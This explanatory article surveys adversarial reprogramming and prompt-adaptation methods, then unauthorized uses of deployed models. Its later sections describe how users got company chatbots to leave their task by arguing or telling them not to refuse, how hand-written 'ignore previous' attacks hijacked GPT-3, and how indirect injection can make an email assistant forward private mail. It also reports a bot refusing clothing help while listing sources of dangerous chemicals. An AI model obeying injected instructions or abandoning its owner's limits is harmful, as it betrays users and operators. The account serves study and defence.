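Replacing the victim model's trained weights with random ones tests whether the original training matters. This test can mislead, because frozen random weights can give worse results than using no victim model at all, as they did in the 2026 study.

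Removing the victim model tests whether it contributes to the result. A fixed frame with a fixed label list can't classify inputs alone, so the test matters most when the input transformation or the label mapping has trained layers. Neekhara and colleagues' comparison of their text program with a one-layer CNN served a similar purpose.

Comparison with a small model trained directly on the task tests whether reprogramming is worth the trouble. Tan and colleagues built one that splits its input into patches and has a single attention layer and a linear output. It came first or second 34 times across their forecasting tests, compared with 33 times for all the methods based on language models combined.

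The three comparisons are informative only if everything else stays the same. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed, partly because the studies use different procedures. It recommends keeping the data, preprocessing, tuning budget and random seeds fixed, and reporting the uncertainty of the difference between the two versions. If an experimenter removes the language model and also changes the preprocessing, the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

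## From adversarial program to prompt tuning and visual prompting

Time-LLM puts trained layers on both sides of a frozen language model. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found a much lighter way to adapt language models by training a few vectors and placing them next to the text. One group took the idea directly from adversarial reprogramming. Others reached almost the same design by automating prompting, in which a person writes a description of the task before the input, sometimes with a few solved examples.

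### A frame made of word vectors

*WARP* ("Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming"), by Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), adapted the 2018 attack on image classifiers to text. The main model it reprogrammed was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights originally trained to fill in words missing from a text.

To classify a film review, the user adds a blank for the model to fill and places several trained vectors, called a soft prompt, around the review. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, like RoBERTa's own embeddings, but it doesn't have to match any word. The review's embeddings don't change, just as the digit didn't change inside the 2018 frame.

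At the position of the blank, the frozen model produces a vector f(T(x)), where x is the review and T inserts the prompt and the blank. The probability of class y is

P(y | x) = exp(v_y · f(T(x))) / Σ_c exp(v_c · f(T(x)))

Here v_y is a trained vector for class y, and the sum is over all classes. Normally RoBERTa compares f(T(x)) with the embedding of every word in its vocabulary to find the word that best fits the blank. The class vectors replace those word embeddings, so they act as a trained label mapping. With 20 prompt vectors and three classes, the user trains 23 × 1,024 = 23,552 numbers, which is less than 0.01% of the number of weights in the model.

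Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested their method on GLUE, a public benchmark of nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their method scored 81.6, which beat every submitted entry with fewer than 25 million trained values. The same RoBERTa model scored 88.1 when fully fine-tuned.

The leaderboard comparison flatters WARP because the small entries it beat used weaker models. The closest, at 80.2, used adapters, which are small trained layers inserted into a frozen network, but it was built on the older model BERT. The researchers also ran the main methods on the same RoBERTa model, with these results on the validation examples:

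| Method | Trained values | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 355 million | 90.2 | 96.4 | 88.9 |
| Adapters | 3 million | 90.4 | 96.3 | 88.3 |
| WARP, 20 prompt vectors | under 25,000 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 84.8 |
| WARP, 1 prompt vector | up to 4,096 | 83.9 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| WARP, class vectors only | up to 3,072 | 70.9 | 89.8 | 72.4 |
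| Linear classifier on averaged features | up to 3,072 | 64.2 | 88.4 | 71.0 |

With the same model, adapters outperformed WARP by 3.5 points on average but trained more than 100 times as many values. The prompt's effect is clearest in the rows for zero and one prompt vectors. Adding a single vector raised the score by 13 points on the sentence-pair task and by 4 on film reviews, where the class vectors alone already did well.

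WARP also worked with only 32 training examples. For this test, the researchers used a different model, ALBERT, started from the embeddings of a written prompt, and took a majority vote of 20 trained prompts. This scored 82.4% and 69.1% on two tasks about whether one text supports another. GPT-3, which has about 175 billion weights and was given the examples in its prompt, scored 75.6% and 69.0%. The researchers report in the abstract that WARP beat GPT-3 on both tasks, but the 0.1-point lead on the second is effectively a tie, and GPT-3 scored higher on that task's development examples.

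Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that it isn't obvious why putting a bitmap around a digit should make an ImageNet classifier classify the digit. They find reprogramming easier to explain for language models, because many language tasks can be written as a sentence to complete, which makes text "a shared space for both program and data".

### Searching for words and training vectors

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues had already automated prompting with real tokens in *AutoPrompt* (2020). They wanted to find out what pretrained language models know, and badly worded prompts can make a model look less capable than it is.

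The search is a variant of the one Wallace and colleagues used to find universal triggers, but it looks for tokens that make the model give each text its correct label, rather than give every text the same wrong label. The result is an adversarial program written in ordinary tokens.

The best prompt for classifying film reviews with RoBERTa put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. The search also picks a few real tokens to represent each class, such as "marvelous" for positive reviews, and adds up the probabilities the model gives them. This prompt classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote, 88.8% for a linear classifier on the model's features, and 96.7% for fine-tuning.

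WARP reached 93.8% on the validation reviews with a single prompt vector, and AutoPrompt reached 91.2% with several tokens. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute WARP's higher score to the larger search space of continuous vectors. But WARP's class vectors also helped, since they reached 89.8% without any prompt. With a few hundred training examples or fewer, Hambardzumyan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods.

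In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang trained vectors that go before the text at every layer of a frozen language model. They used GPT-2 to turn tables into text and BART to write summaries. The method trained only 0.1% as many values as the model has weights, yet it performed comparably to fine-tuning on the full dataset and better when data were scarce. It needed an extra training trick for stability, and according to the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), with little data it was more sensitive to its starting values than prompts made of real words were.

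Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified this by placing trained vectors only at the input. They called the method prompt tuning and tested it on T5, a family of Google language models. It caught up with full fine-tuning as the models grew to billions of weights. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to methods that train few values, the two become comparable at about 10 billion weights. The largest T5, with 11 billion, did as well with 5 trained vectors as with 150. The guide also reports that the extra vectors slow the model down every time it runs.

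| Method | What training finds | Where it enters the model | Can a person type it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | Tokens for the prompt and for the answers | Among the tokens of the text | Yes |
| WARP | Prompt vectors and one vector per class | Among the embeddings, and at the output | No |
| Prefix tuning | Prompt vectors | In front of the text, at every layer | No |
| Prompt tuning | Prompt vectors | In front of the text, at the embeddings only | No |

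The property in the last column determines who can use the result. Anyone who can send text to the model can enter AutoPrompt's tokens, although finding them requires access to the model's weights. An outsider can't use a soft prompt against a hosted service that accepts only text.

Of the four groups, only Hambardzumyan and colleagues present their method as adversarial reprogramming. AutoPrompt also descends from an adversarial attack, but through the universal triggers. Li and Liang say prompting inspired their method, and Lester and colleagues describe theirs as a simplification of prefix tuning, so these two methods seem to have developed separately from the adversarial work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call prefix tuning "parallel work".

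### Prompts made of pixels

The two lines of work met again in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022), where Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues asked whether prompting would also work for images. They trained a single pattern of pixels that adapts a frozen vision model to a new task. Their first version overlooked adversarial reprogramming, and readers pointed out the connection. In the revision, they dropped the claim that the method was new and wrote that, for ordinary vision models, it is "essentially the same as adversarial reprogramming".

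In a slight change from the 2018 setup, Bahng and colleagues enlarge every picture to fill the 224-pixel input and add the pattern to a 30-pixel-wide border of the picture, which gives 69,840 trainable values. They test this on three image classifiers and on CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with texts such as "This is a photo of a dog". They mainly compare the method with a linear probe, which replaces the network's final layer with a newly trained one and leaves the rest frozen. The table gives CLIP's percentage accuracy on six of the twelve tasks and its average over all twelve.

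| Task | No visual prompt | Visual prompt | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 5.1 | 88.4 | 65.4 | 95.7 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 20.2 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 94.4 |
| Satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 40.0 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 89.0 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| Food | 79.8 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| Flowers | 61.9 | 70.3 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| Average of twelve tasks | 54.2 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |

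The visual prompt beat the linear probe on the first three tasks and did worse on the other nine. Bahng and colleagues found that prompts tended to help most when the pictures resembled each other and looked unlike ImageNet photographs. A single pattern may be enough to adjust the model to one kind of unfamiliar picture, but not to many kinds at once.

The two methods also act at opposite ends of the network. A linear probe can only reweight features the network already computes, while a pattern at the input can change the features themselves. If the existing features contain little information about which digit a picture shows, no final layer can recover the digit. This would explain the 23-point lead on house numbers, although the experiments don't test it directly.

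Some of the large gains came from poor starting points. Without a visual prompt, CLIP scored 5.1% on house numbers, below the 10% expected from guessing. On the satellite task, the researchers varied the wording of the text and found that the visual prompt helped more when the wording was worse.

The three ordinary classifiers did much worse, averaging 26% to 33% with visual prompts and about 72% with linear probes. Bahng and colleagues had matched the classes arbitrarily, which probably explains part of the gap. In a small test with cats and dogs, ResNet 50 reached 100% accuracy when the researchers mapped dogs to a dog class and cats to a cat class, and 62.5% when they swapped the two.

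They also tested CLIP on pictures from sources that weren't in the training data, such as tissue samples from other hospitals. On the tissue samples, the visual prompt scored 89.8%, ahead of the linear probe (84.9%) and fine-tuning (83.3%). It trailed both on the other two tasks, and its average across all three was 4.5 points below the linear probe's, about the same gap as on the twelve ordinary tasks.

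### Visual prompts inside the network

Some researchers put the prompt inside the network instead. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, reserve the name "visual prompting" for changes to pixels and call the internal version "visual prompt tuning". Besides the tokens for the patches of a picture, a vision transformer has a class token that collects information for the final answer. Visual prompt tuning inserts m trained vectors into this sequence:

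[class token; p₁, …, p_m; patch₁, …, patch_N]

The shallow version adds vectors once, before the first layer, and resembles prompt tuning for text. The deep version adds new vectors at every layer, like prefix tuning. Both usually train a new final layer too, so comparing them with a linear probe shows what the prompt adds beyond training that layer alone. Visual prompting usually trains only the pattern and uses the model's existing outputs.

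The prompt vectors typically amount to less than 0.5% of the model's weights, but training only them doesn't reduce memory use by a similar factor. Xiao and colleagues point out that the gradient still has to pass through the whole frozen network. The computer must therefore keep the intermediate results of every layer, which usually take up most of the memory. The same is true of pixel prompts.

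The survey lists 26 representative methods up to early 2026, 16 of which work on tokens and 10 on pixels. Many of the newer ones use a small network to generate a different prompt for each picture, because a fixed pattern can't adapt to differences between pictures. This can improve accuracy but adds computation whenever the model runs. The survey also includes points or boxes that a user draws to show a model which object to outline. These need no training, so "visual prompt" now covers much more than methods descended from the 2018 frame.

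Pixel prompts keep one clear advantage because they work through an interface that accepts only pictures, but in practice this advantage is limited. A user who can compute gradients through the model can usually train a final layer too, and for ten classes that layer needs fewer than 10,000 weights, compared with 69,840 values in the border. A user who can't compute gradients has to train the pattern by queries, which achieved almost nothing on GPT-4o in the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues. Pixel prompts are most useful to someone who has a copy of the model to train on but must run the task on a system they can't modify.

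### When a soft prompt decodes to the wrong text

A soft prompt can't be typed, but replacing each of its vectors with the closest token turns it into text. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this text can be a completely wrong description of what the prompt does.

They measure closeness by the dot product. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "good" with the embedding (1, 0) and "bad" with (0, 1). The vectors (3, 1) and (2, −5) both decode to "good", although they are very different inputs to the model. Infinitely many vectors decode to each token, and the many layers that follow can turn small differences between these vectors into different behaviour.

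To exploit this, the researchers trained soft prompts for GPT-2 by minimizing

ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − e‖² / L

where ℓ(p) is the loss on the task, e contains the embeddings of a text chosen in advance, L is the number of tokens, and γ was usually 0.01. The second term pulls the prompt towards the chosen text. They used five classification tasks and 62 texts, consisting of instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences from a large collection.

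On average, the prompts were 0.6% to 2.3% less accurate than soft prompts trained without the second term. The decoded text overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on four of the five tasks and by 86% on the fifth. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy and decoded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews and decoded to a line of computer code. The paper's first illustration shows a prompt that classifies sentiment but reads as an instruction to flip it.

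Prompts trained to decode to a correct description of the task lost about 1.6% of their accuracy, roughly as much as those that decoded to irrelevant text. Larger models lost less. On film reviews, the smallest GPT-2 lost 1.2% and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, lost 0.2%. Very short prompts were the exception, since with four tokens it was hard to match the chosen text and keep the accuracy.

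These prompts were built to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary soft prompt will decode to a fluent but false description. Ordinary soft prompts tend to decode to nothing recognisable. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found no meaningful words near WARP's prompt vectors, although some class vectors made sense, such as the one for "contradiction", which was close to "Unless".

The result matters most when one person supplies a soft prompt and another relies on it. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority but decodes to a harmless description. Customers would have to test how the prompt behaves, because the decoded text is not evidence of what it does.

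### One formula for prompts and programs

Many researchers now treat all these methods as variations on one idea. The 2025 survey by Ye and colleagues puts model reprogramming, prompt tuning and written instructions under a single formula, which in simplified form is

f′(x) = O(f(I(x, c)))

As in the 2018 version, I prepares the input x for the frozen model f, and O converts the output into an answer. The formula adds the context c, which can contain instructions or solved examples, and it lets I act on the model's inner layers as well as its input. Ye and colleagues then sort methods by four choices:

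| Method | Source of the added material | Where it acts | How it combines with the input | Output step O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 frame | Training | Pixels | Addition | List of matching labels |
| Prompt tuning | Training | Embeddings | Placed in front | Often none |
| Prefix tuning | Training | Inner layers | Placed in front | Often none |
| Written instructions and examples | A person | Input text | Placed alongside | None, or a rule that extracts the answer |

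Material that acts on the input can work through queries alone, while material that acts on embeddings or inner layers needs access to the model's internals. Label mapping gets much more attention in the literature on image classifiers than in the literature on chatbots because a classifier can only output fixed classes, while a language model can write the answer.

However, the formula fits so many methods that it does little to explain why any of them works. The survey also applies it to adapters, which put new trained layers inside the network, and to systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. Ye and colleagues list as open questions why and when reprogramming works, and how far it reuses existing features instead of forcing new computation.

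The survey also goes beyond its evidence when it cites Bahng and colleagues for the claim that the gap between input-level reprogramming and fine-tuning follows a power law in model size. They report that larger vision models didn't necessarily do better with visual prompts. The big jump in their results was between ordinary classifiers and CLIP, which differ in training and in how they produce labels.

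The formula also doesn't represent who controls the input. In the 2018 attack, one person chooses the program, supplies the digits and reads the answers, against the owner's wishes. In prompt tuning, the person who runs the model does all of this legitimately, using the same mathematics. In a deployed assistant, a stranger's text arrives in x, but the model may treat any instructions in it like the owner's instructions in c. The survey discusses this danger, called prompt injection, as an ethical and security concern outside the formula.

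The formula also doesn't separate programs that work through their meaning from those that don't. The survey mainly divides prompts into fixed ones, which people write, and learnable ones, which it equates with soft prompts. AutoPrompt fits neither category, because its prompts are learned but consist of real tokens. One of them, "Atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", is text, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the task is to judge a film.

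A written instruction can work without any training examples because the model has already learned how such text relates to what follows. An adversarial program usually needs many examples and is fitted to one model. Ye and colleagues note that soft prompts rarely transfer even to another model of similar size, and that written prompts may transfer better but can be sensitive to small changes in wording. So even plain instructions don't work purely through their meaning. Rewording a prompt and running it on a second model would give a rough measure of how much of its effect comes from its meaning.

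## Unauthorized use of deployed models

Elsayed and colleagues presented reprogramming as a security threat in which someone uses a model for tasks its owner never offered. They compared it to two older ideas from computer security, parasitic computing and weird machines.

### Parasitic computing and weird machines

In 2001, researchers at the University of Notre Dame got web servers on three continents to solve a logic problem without the owners' knowledge. They used the checksum, a test for messages damaged in transit. The sender adds up the message in blocks of 16 bits and puts a number based on the total in the header. The receiving computer adds up the blocks again and drops the message if the totals don't match.

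The researchers' example had 16 variables, each either 0 or 1, arranged in eight pairs. Some pairs had to contain exactly one 1, and others had to contain two. Addition can check both conditions. With each variable written as a two-bit number, a pair with exactly one 1 gives 01 + 00 = 01, and a pair with two gives 01 + 01 = 10. The researchers therefore knew the total a correct solution would produce. They put the matching checksum in the header and sent a separate message for each of the 65,536 possible solutions.

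Only messages with a correct solution passed the test. The web server couldn't interpret them as requests, so it replied with an error such as "page not found", and the researchers took each error as a sign that they had found a solution. The method sometimes missed a correct solution. When the researchers sent one repeatedly, the share of messages that got no reply ranged from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 17,000, depending on the server.

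A weird machine is a more powerful exploit, in which carefully crafted inputs let an attacker run arbitrary code on someone else's computer.

Adversarial reprogramming resembles both, because the attacker sends valid inputs, leaves the system unchanged and interprets its ordinary outputs in a new way. But Elsayed and colleagues note that their attack doesn't rely on a communication protocol or give the attacker access to the host computer. An image classifier runs the same layers in the same order on every picture, so an adversarial program can't make it open a file or repeat a step.

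"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" suggested that recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, might allow more flexible reprogramming. Some are Turing complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can. An attacker would need inputs that make the network add one to a counter, subtract one, and shift its attention to another part of the input when the counter is zero. The attacker could then combine these operations into other programs. Neekhara and colleagues later reprogrammed recurrent text classifiers, but only to sort texts into different classes, not to do general-purpose computing.

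### The CAPTCHA scenario

The most direct danger Elsayed and colleagues describe is theft of computing power. In their example, an attacker makes the image classifier in an online photo service solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from automated programs, and uses the solutions to open spam accounts.

The scenario leaves out some difficulties. A photo service normally keeps its classifier's weights private, so the attacker would have to train the program by querying the classifier or by using a similar model. The attacker would also need to see the classifier's labels, but some photo services use these only for searching or sorting albums.

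A classifier gives only one label per picture. A CAPTCHA made of six letters or digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible answers, so the attacker would have to cut it into single characters first. If the program read each character with 97.5% accuracy, the best result on MNIST, it would get all six right 86% of the time. Photographs are harder. At 69% accuracy, the best result on CIFAR-10, the program would label nine photographs correctly only about 3.5% of the time, though even that might be enough for a spammer if the website allowed unlimited attempts.

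Some CAPTCHAs wouldn't require reprogramming. If the puzzle asks for pictures of traffic lights, an ImageNet classifier already has a class for them, so the spammer only has to submit the pictures to the classifier.

### When theft pays

An attacker who wants cheap computation has to compare reprogramming with training a small model of their own. Reprogramming is cheaper if

T_p + n·q < T_m + n·m

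where T_p is the cost of training the adversarial program, T_m is the cost of training the small model, n is the number of inputs to classify, q is the price of one query, and m is the cost of running the small model once.

An attacker who wants to classify handwritten digits is much better off running a small model. LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s, classifies about 99% of digits correctly, using about 400,000 multiplications for each. To use the reprogrammed Inception V3 instead, the attacker has to fill in a picture of 268,203 values and send it to the service, which may take as much work as running LeNet-5. Parasitic computing had the same problem, because sending and receiving a message took far more work than the few additions the server performed.

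Training the program also takes a lot of computation. For the digit task, Elsayed and colleagues used four GPUs to train the program for Inception V3. One forward run of Inception V3 takes roughly 5.7 billion multiplications, so the forward runs for 24 million training images take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Training LeNet-5 for 20 passes through the 60,000 digits takes less than a 200,000th of that. An attacker who can compute gradients through Inception V3 already has a copy of it, and could run that copy instead of someone else's.

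Training through queries doesn't solve the problem if the attacker pays for them. Tsai and colleagues paid Clarifai about a dollar per thousand queries. If a small model classifies 1,000 pictures per second on a GPU that costs $2 an hour, a thousand pictures cost about 0.06 cents, so each paid query costs about 1,800 times as much as a run of the small model. The attacker loses more money with every picture, and isn't really stealing computation, because they are paying the normal price for it.

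If the service is free, q is close to zero and the attacker can eventually save money. If training the program costs $24 more than training the small model, the attacker breaks even after about 43 million pictures. That would give the provider plenty of time to notice, and stateful detection could force the attacker to keep opening new accounts.

Reprogramming makes more sense when the attacker can't easily train a small model to do the task. They might have too few labelled examples, as with the medical images that Tsai and colleagues used, or the task might be too difficult for any small model.

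### Breaking the provider's rules

Elsayed and colleagues consider it a major danger that an attacker might use someone else's model for a task that violates the provider's code of ethics. This problem is separate from theft, because a customer who pays for every query can still break the rules. For example, Cerreta and Costa reprogrammed a filter for indecent pictures to sort faces by demographic group, a task that many providers would forbid.

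The danger is limited for tasks that are easy to do elsewhere. Someone who wants to sort faces can train or download a classifier, so blocking them from one service wouldn't prevent much harm. The provider might still care, because the forbidden work would run on its computers.

Salem, Backes and Zhang describe a related attack during training, called model hijacking. The attacker uses a separate network to disguise examples of their own task as ordinary data, pairs each answer to that task with one of the model's labels, and slips the examples into the owner's training data. The owner unknowingly trains a model that does both tasks, and could be blamed for offering an illegal or unethical service. Like reprogramming, this attack uses a label mapping, but it changes the model's weights. The attacker also needs a way into the training data, while someone who reprograms a model can begin after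 it is deployed.

### Company chatbots as free assistants

Shepherd, reviewing the 2018 paper and two later ones, calls reprogramming relatively simple and cost-effective for attackers, partly because one result cost under $24. Neither the review nor the 2018 paper reports an attack outside research, and the 2018 paper presents its examples of misuse as possibilities. Microsoft included reprogramming in its 2019 list of ways machine learning systems can fail, but that doesn't mean anyone has used it in an attack.

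Unauthorized use is easier to find with chatbots, and it doesn't involve a trained program. Many companies build customer service bots on general-purpose language models and restrict them to company business with a system prompt, a set of instructions that customers don't see. Customers can try asking for something else in plain English. They have no program to train, and no small model could replace the language model, so unauthorized use is more attractive here than in the comparison with LeNet-5.

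The best-documented example is Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reproduced examples of misuse that people had posted on social media, including requests for code that prints the Fibonacci sequence and for a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. According to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, Reddit users worked out in late 2025 that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude. They claimed that Amazon used a simple keyword filter to block general questions, and that they could get past it by arguing with the bot or telling it not to refuse.

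Some of the other famous cases may be fake. Posts with up to 1.6 million views claimed that McDonald's support bot would debug Python code. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent.

Accounts conflict on whether Pepper, the bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write code. In March 2026, the chief executive of Docket posted an exchange in which Pepper answered coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the post as genuine and reported that Chipotle had fixed the problem. It also lists Docket among the companies whose products test customer service bots, so the chief executive had a commercial interest in the story. Chipotle told CIO that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative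 AI and couldn't code, but didn't answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use.

In June 2026, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that a developer, Maksim Soltan, had worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with Chipotle's servers. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and released it as "ChipotlAI Max". Chipotle quickly changed its system to block the tool. Named developers, public code and a reported fix are better evidence than a screenshot, and they are hard to reconcile with Chipotle's denial. But the article doesn't describe an independent test of the tool, and Chipotle might have changed the software behind Pepper after March.

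Lists of chatbot failures often include other kinds of incidents. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery firm DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem criticising the company, as The Conversation's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* recounts. A month earlier, someone got a Chevrolet dealer's bot to agree to sell a $76,000 car for a dollar, though the dealer didn't honour the offer. These users diverted the bots, but to embarrass the companies or get a bargain. Nobody diverted the Woolworths bot, and the supermarket's remarks suggest that an old script made it talk about its mother when a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth.

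### What freeloading costs

Language model providers usually charge by the token. A security specialist quoted by CIO estimates that an ordinary customer service conversation uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000. He suggests that freeloaders could make up 5% of the traffic, though this is an assumption and the article gives no measurements. If 5% of requests were freeloaders' coding requests and the rest were ordinary conversations, the freeloaders would use more than a quarter of the tokens.

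If 950 of 1,000 conversations use 250 tokens each and the other 50, from freeloaders, use 2,000 each, the freeloaders account for 100,000 of the 337,500 tokens, or about 30%. The company's bill is 35% higher than if all 1,000 conversations were ordinary. At $15 per million tokens, though, the freeloaders' 100,000 tokens cost only $1.50. A Gartner analyst also told the magazine that most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models, so he doubts that the misuse will do much financial damage.

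The security specialist said company bots often have no usage limits, while free ChatGPT accounts soon reach theirs. This makes company bots attractive for heavy use, which ChipotlAI Max was meant to make convenient. The lack of limits also allows what the magazine calls a "denial of wallet" attack, in which someone floods a pay-as-you-go service with requests to run up the owner's bill.

### Off-purpose use, terms of use and stolen accounts

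Some people online suggested that ChipotlAI Max violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorized access to protected computers. Lawyers interviewed by Gizmodo thought this was very unlikely because anyone can use such bots for free, and one compared this use to taking too many free samples at Costco.

Breaking the terms of use is a more likely basis for a lawsuit. Chipotle's terms forbid users from modifying its services except as needed for their intended purpose, but a law professor told the outlet that damages would be hard to quantify. She saw a greater legal risk in Dezendorf's instructions for doing the same to the bots of companies such as Home Depot and Expedia, because the instructions could help show intent. Dezendorf said the project was "definitely not legal".

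Stealing an account is a different kind of misuse. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes malware that copies session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and API keys, which let software use a service. The thief can then use the AI service at the account holder's expense. The consultancy Thoughtworks says that researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the name "LLMjacking" for such attacks.

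The thief in these cases uses the model for the kind of work it was built to do, but on someone else's account. Better account security can stop that, but it wouldn't stop someone from asking Rufus for Python code through the ordinary chat window.

### Keeping a chatbot to its purpose

Off-purpose use is easier to detect in a chatbot than in an image classifier, because the chatbot's answers show what task it is doing. A burrito restaurant's chatbot that writes Python is obviously off task, but a classifier that returns "goldfish" may have been given a picture of a goldfish. The chatbot's owner can therefore look for misuse in both the questions and the answers.

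The specialists interviewed by CIO suggest several ways of doing this:

- A second language model can review each question, but this costs tokens and may slow the bot down. Running the review while the bot prepares its answer would reduce the delay.
- A limit on the length of answers makes coding requests less useful, but users can split a request into smaller parts, and customers with complicated questions may be cut off.
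- Monitoring the tokens used in each conversation can pick out the ones that don't look like customer service.
- A small language model trained for one subject leaves less to exploit, but one analyst considers this the most expensive choice.

An analyst quoted by CX Foundation recommends enforcing the limits in the product itself, not only in the prompt, so that the bot refuses or redirects anything unrelated to its job. Neither article gives test results for any of these measures, so it isn't clear how well they work.

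The main risk of a filter is that it blocks real customers. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the 50 freeloaders in the earlier example and wrongly blocks 2% of the 950 customers. It stops 45 freeloaders, which saves $1.35, and turns away 19 customers. A company that cares only about its token bill might reasonably leave the filter out. Preventing harmful answers is a better reason to have one. Fast Company reports that Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing and then gave a detailed list of places to get dangerous chemicals.

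## Goal hijacking by plain instructions and by optimized inputs

Customers hijacked the goal of Amazon's Rufus with ordinary sentences when they got it to write code. An attacker can also use a computer search to find an input that hijacks a model's goal more reliably, and this approach is much closer to the 2018 method.

### Direct and indirect injection

*AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) defines goal hijacking as an attack in which an input P makes a model pursue a goal G′ instead of the goal G set by its system prompt S. In the paper's example, the system prompt's goal is to correct the grammar of a sentence, and the attacker's input makes the model output that it hates humans.

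Attackers usually hijack a model's goal through prompt injection, which places text in the model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions to follow. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists goal hijacking as one of two forms of prompt injection. The other is prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the model to reveal its hidden system prompt.

Injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the application. It is indirect if the text arrives in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. Indirect injection is often more serious because the user is a victim too. For example, if someone asks an assistant with access to their email to summarise a web page, the page's author may be able to make the assistant forward private emails to a stranger.

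Jailbreaking is a related attack in which the attacker tries to get a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as harmless, while an injection disguises ordinary input as instructions from the system. An injected request can be harmless, such as asking a shop's chatbot for a pasta recipe, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent injection.

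### Instructions and data in one sequence

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, trace the weakness to the way applications build their prompts. An application usually pastes the user's document into a template with a fixed instruction, such as "Translate the following text into French", and sends everything to the model as one sequence of tokens. The model can take instructions from any part of that sequence, so it has to use wording and context to distinguish instructions from text to process.

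Other software can avoid this problem. A program can send a database its command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Many chat models use special markers to show where an instruction begins and ends, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and an attacker may be able to imitate them.

A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A user who pastes in an email and asks for help with it wants the assistant to notice that the sender has asked for three possible dates. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, with the owner's above the user's and the user's above those in a web page. This helps the model judge which instructions to follow, but it can still judge wrongly.

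### Plain instructions against GPT-3

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first formal study of the attack, *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications, put an attack where the user's text would go, and counted a success if GPT-3 printed a particular string. The attacks were all short and written by hand, and were built from interchangeable parts: an instruction to disregard the earlier task, a row of separating characters, and the string to print.

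The best attack using the standard string, a hostile sentence about humans, worked 58.6% of the time. A harmless string raised the rate to 70.0%, and a more violent one lowered it to 49.3%. With the standard string but without the separating characters, the attack worked 43.6% of the time. Prompt leaking was harder. The best of three wordings worked 23.6% of the time, and the worst worked 2.9% of the time, or on one application in 35.

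They also compared five versions of GPT-3. The attack worked 13.8% of the time on the smallest and 58.6% on the most capable, and they concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. The three models in between scored 29.5%, 23.8% and 30.5%, with no clear trend, so the conclusion depends heavily on the result for the most capable model. A weak model may also fail to print the string because it is bad at following instructions, including the attacker's.

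The test is narrow, because an attack that always prints the same string turns the model into a constant function. Success shows that the model dropped its task, but not that the attacker could make it do any task they chose. Still, the attackers needed only a text box, and didn't need the model's weights, training examples or computing power. Perez and Ribeiro stress that people with little skill could do the same.

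### Success rates on 2025 and 2026 models

Developers now publish similar figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these tests use indirect injection, because models increasingly work as agents that read web pages and files and act for their users.

The success rate of an attack depends heavily on the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

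If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate after 100 attempts is much lower, so attacks must work quickly in some situations and almost never in others.

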